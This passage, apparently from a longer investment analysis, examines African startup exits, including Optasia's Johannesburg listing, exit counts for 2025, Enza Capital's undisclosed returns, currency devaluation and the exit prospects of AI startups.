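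Waha Capital, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had bought a 20% stake in September 2017 and sold its last shares at the listing eight years later. It reported $119 million in proceeds, a return of four times its money and an internal rate of return of 25%. That multiple would equal only about 19% a year if all the money had arrived at the end, so Waha must have received some of it much sooner. It had sold more than half of its stake before the listing.

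Ethos Capital's experience was similar. It invests through funds managed by Ethos Private Equity, which paid $50 million for 20% of Optasia, then called Channel VAS, in December 2018, according to MergerLinks' *Ethos Private Equity invested $50m in Channel VAS* (2018). Ethos Capital got about R76 million from a partial sale in 2020, at 1.6 times cost. It expected about R134 million from another sale in 2025, and received R360 million when Optasia listed. Almost seven years after the investment, it still held shares worth about R1.05 billion that it could not sell until May 2026.

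LLH Capital also sold a large part of its stake, but its profit and holding period are not public. Billionaires.Africa's *Optasia investors are unsettled as founder Bassim Haidar exits* (2026) reported that Haidar, who founded the company in 2012, had cut his stake from 19.3% to 1.5% within months, mostly through a R1.48 billion sale to FirstRand. The banks running the listing had to waive his lock-up before he could sell.

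This is good evidence that Johannesburg investors will buy a large, profitable African technology company, but weak evidence about young AI startups. Optasia was already five years old when Waha invested, and Ethos invested a year later at a valuation of $250 million. By 2025, Optasia had revenue of $265 million and a net profit of $43 million. Enza usually invests at a much earlier stage, in companies that may have hardly any customers.

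Listing also cost Optasia $23.4 million, more than the AI Africa Fund raised in its first close. Optasia is registered in the British Virgin Islands and run from Dubai, so a company with a simpler structure could list for less, but a startup worth $30 million could not justify even a quarter of what Optasia paid.

It is also unclear how much of Optasia's success comes from AI. Its agreements with phone operators may matter at least as much, and a competitor with better software would still need them. Moyo (2026) reports in *Optasia H1 revenue rises 58% to $185.3m* that revenue grew 58% in the first half of 2026. But McLeod (2026) calculated in *Optasia's own targets point to a much slower second half* that the company's target for the year implies second-half growth of as little as 8%.

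### How many exits there are

African startup exits reached a record in 2025, though the total depends on who is counting. AVCA's broader count, which covers private funds of every kind, was the second-highest on record:

| Count | Exits in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AVCA | 34 | Companies backed by venture funds |
| Cuvellier Giacomelli | 48 | Announced startup exits |
| TechCabal | 67 | Startup mergers and acquisitions |
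| AVCA, all private capital | 81 | Exits by private funds of every kind |

The first count is the most relevant to Enza. It rose by 31% from the 26 such exits AVCA counted in 2024. But AVCA's *2025 Venture Capital in Africa Report* also counted 506 venture deals in 2025, about 15 for every exit. TechCabal's count, reported by Nairametrics (2026), includes the acquisition of Eargo, an American business, by HearX, a South African hearing company. A deal in which the African company is the buyer may not pay its investors anything.

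Launch Base Africa cites an AVCA figure of 426 venture exits from 2015 to 2023. That averages about 47 a year, which is hard to reconcile with AVCA calling 34 a new high. The 426 probably includes private equity exits.

Acquisitions by other companies made up more than 70% of venture-backed exits in 2025, by both number and value, according to Africa Global Funds (2026). Tech Economy reported only four listings in 2025 across all kinds of private funds, while sales from one investment firm to another reached a record 26% of exits. TechCabal's *Africa’s startup exits are shifting from IPO dreams to local buyers* (2026) attributes the rise in exits partly to limited partners pressing for cash and partly to companies that last raised money at 2021 prices and now need more than short-term loans can provide.

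Cuvellier Giacomelli counted 25 announced exits in the first half of 2026, up from 21 a year earlier. He warns that some exits are distressed sales, or deals in which the buyer mainly wants the staff. Mono reportedly sold for less than its earlier $50 million valuation, though its first investors may still have made a good profit. The sale of 80% of Pay@, a South African payments company, was a better result, at about $62 million.

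Southern Africa had the highest exit value of any African region in 2025, at $288 million. That is small for a fund that would need its companies to be worth about $1.8 billion together if it reaches its target size. Enza would have several years to sell, and one very large exit could make a big difference, but it can't count on regularly finding buyers at that scale.

Some companies never find a buyer. Medsaf, a Nigerian startup, ran out of cash, failed to complete a sale and shut down, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Startup Market Tightens As Major Deals Collapse in 2025* (2026). Lipa Later, a Kenyan lender that had raised nearly $10 million, went into administration.

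More exits wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. American venture-backed companies had 1,463 exits worth $217.1 billion in 2025, and NVCA still found that limited partners were getting less cash back.

### Enza's own record

Enza has not published its funds' DPI, and no exit from its portfolio appears in public sources on the firm. StartupList Africa tracks 25 of its more than 40 companies and mentions no sale of any of them.

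Sendy, a Kenyan logistics company and one of Enza's investments, went into administration in 2023. The size of the loss is not public, but Enza probably recovered little or nothing, because creditors are paid before shareholders in an insolvency. One failure is not unusual in a portfolio of this size, and others may have gone unreported.

Two other companies have raised further funding since Enza first invested in them. Djamo, an Ivorian fintech whose Series A Enza co-led, raised $17 million in 2025, and the Nigerian software company SeamlessHR raised $9 million. That suggests both are doing reasonably well, but without the share prices, it isn't possible to say whether Enza's stake in either has risen in value, or by how much.

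Enza's investment in Autochek, which finances car purchases in Nigeria and other African countries, is harder to judge. Enza joined the company's $13.1 million round in 2021, when investors were paying high prices for African startups, and the naira has since lost most of its dollar value. Even if Autochek has grown a great deal, Enza's stake could be worth less in dollars than Enza paid for it.

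Startup databases can't settle the matter. An older StartupList Africa page lists over $159 million in investments by Enza Capital, nearly three times what the firm had under management in 2023. The figure probably counts the full value of each round Enza joined, including other investors' money. The page also lists one investment in the Nigerian company Vendease five times.

The funds' accounts would show how much limited partners have paid in and got back, what value Enza puts on each company, and which investments it has written off. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether Enza has quietly resold shares at a profit or sold nothing. Launch Africa didn't name the companies behind its 11 exits, so a lack of announcements from Enza is weak evidence that it has had none. Investors considering the AI Africa Fund can presumably ask to see the accounts.

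If Enza's first fund has a DPI near zero, that wouldn't be strong evidence of poor performance, because the firm started only in 2019 and many American funds of a similar age have paid out nothing.

### What a falling currency does to returns

Suppose a Nigerian startup doubles its yearly revenue in naira over five years, while the naira loses half its value against the dollar:

| | At investment | Five years later |
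|---|---|---|
| Local revenue | 2 billion naira | 4 billion naira |
| Naira per dollar | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Revenue in dollars | $2 million | $2 million |
| Company's value at five times revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Value of a 10% stake | $1 million | $1 million |

The startup's naira revenue has doubled, but the fund has made nothing on its $1 million, before fees. Naira revenue would have had to quadruple for the fund to double its money. Prices tend to rise when a currency falls, so some of the revenue growth may come from higher prices, and the startup might be selling no more than before.

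Optasia shows that a company can grow despite currency devaluation. According to Ethos Capital's 2024 results, summarised in Quartr's *EPE Capital Partners (EPE) H2 2024 earnings summary*, a severe naira devaluation hurt Optasia, but its operating profit still rose 10% in dollars. It operates in 38 countries, and Nigeria now provides only 14% of its revenue. A two-year-old startup with customers in one country has no revenue from elsewhere to offset such a loss.

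### Whether AI companies will do better

The optimistic case for a fund like Enza's is that AI companies can sell abroad from the start and need less money to grow. Foreign customers pay in dollars or euros, which avoids the problem in the table. They may also make the company more valuable. George said in 2024 that a Silicon Valley payments company might sell for 20 times its annual recurring revenue, and a similar Nigerian one for 10. If buyers priced an African exporter like its foreign competitors, the same revenue would be worth twice as much.

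InstaDeep is the best example. It began in Tunis in 2014 and sold AI systems to large European companies, including the German drug company BioNTech, which bought it in 2023 for about £362 million upfront. TechCabal Insights' *The State of Startup Exits in Africa in 5 Charts* lists that sale and the American company Stripe's $200 million purchase of the Nigerian payments company Paystack among the deals that drew global attention to African startups.

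When a startup needs less capital, a fund that invested early keeps a larger share of it. If a fund buys 20% of a startup that never raises money again, a $30 million sale brings it $6 million. After three later rounds like those in the earlier dilution example, its stake would be 10.24% and it would get about $3.1 million, or less if later investors used their liquidation preferences. A sale of the size reported for Mono could therefore be a good or a poor result, depending on how much the company had raised.

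Some evidence points the other way. InstaDeep raised $100 million the year before its sale, so it wasn't frugal. Optasia earned 88.5% of its 2025 revenue in Africa and carried more than $100 million of debt, but its early investors did very well.

Selling abroad can also make a startup less attractive to the buyers active in Africa. Bolttech, a Singaporean insurance technology company, bought Kenya's mTek to enter the East African market. A buyer like that wants local customers and licences, which a startup with customers only in Europe doesn't have.

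AI-enabled businesses with local customers may do fine. George told Stanford Seed that Launch Africa's first fund had backed a debt collector that uses AI to tell people who can't pay from those who won't. One of the fund's 11 exits was a debt-recovery company, quite possibly the same one.

Few African AI companies are old enough to have had an exit, so there is too little evidence to settle the question. Low capital needs look like the more dependable advantage, since they leave the fund with a larger share whoever the buyer is. They also matter more when money is scarce, and Launch Base Africa's *Meet the South African ‘Sharks’ Hunting AI Deals* (2025) links to a newer report of a collapse in disclosed funding for African AI. A startup that can become profitable on its seed money can wait for a good offer, while one that needs a Series A within a year may have to accept whatever offer it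 gets.
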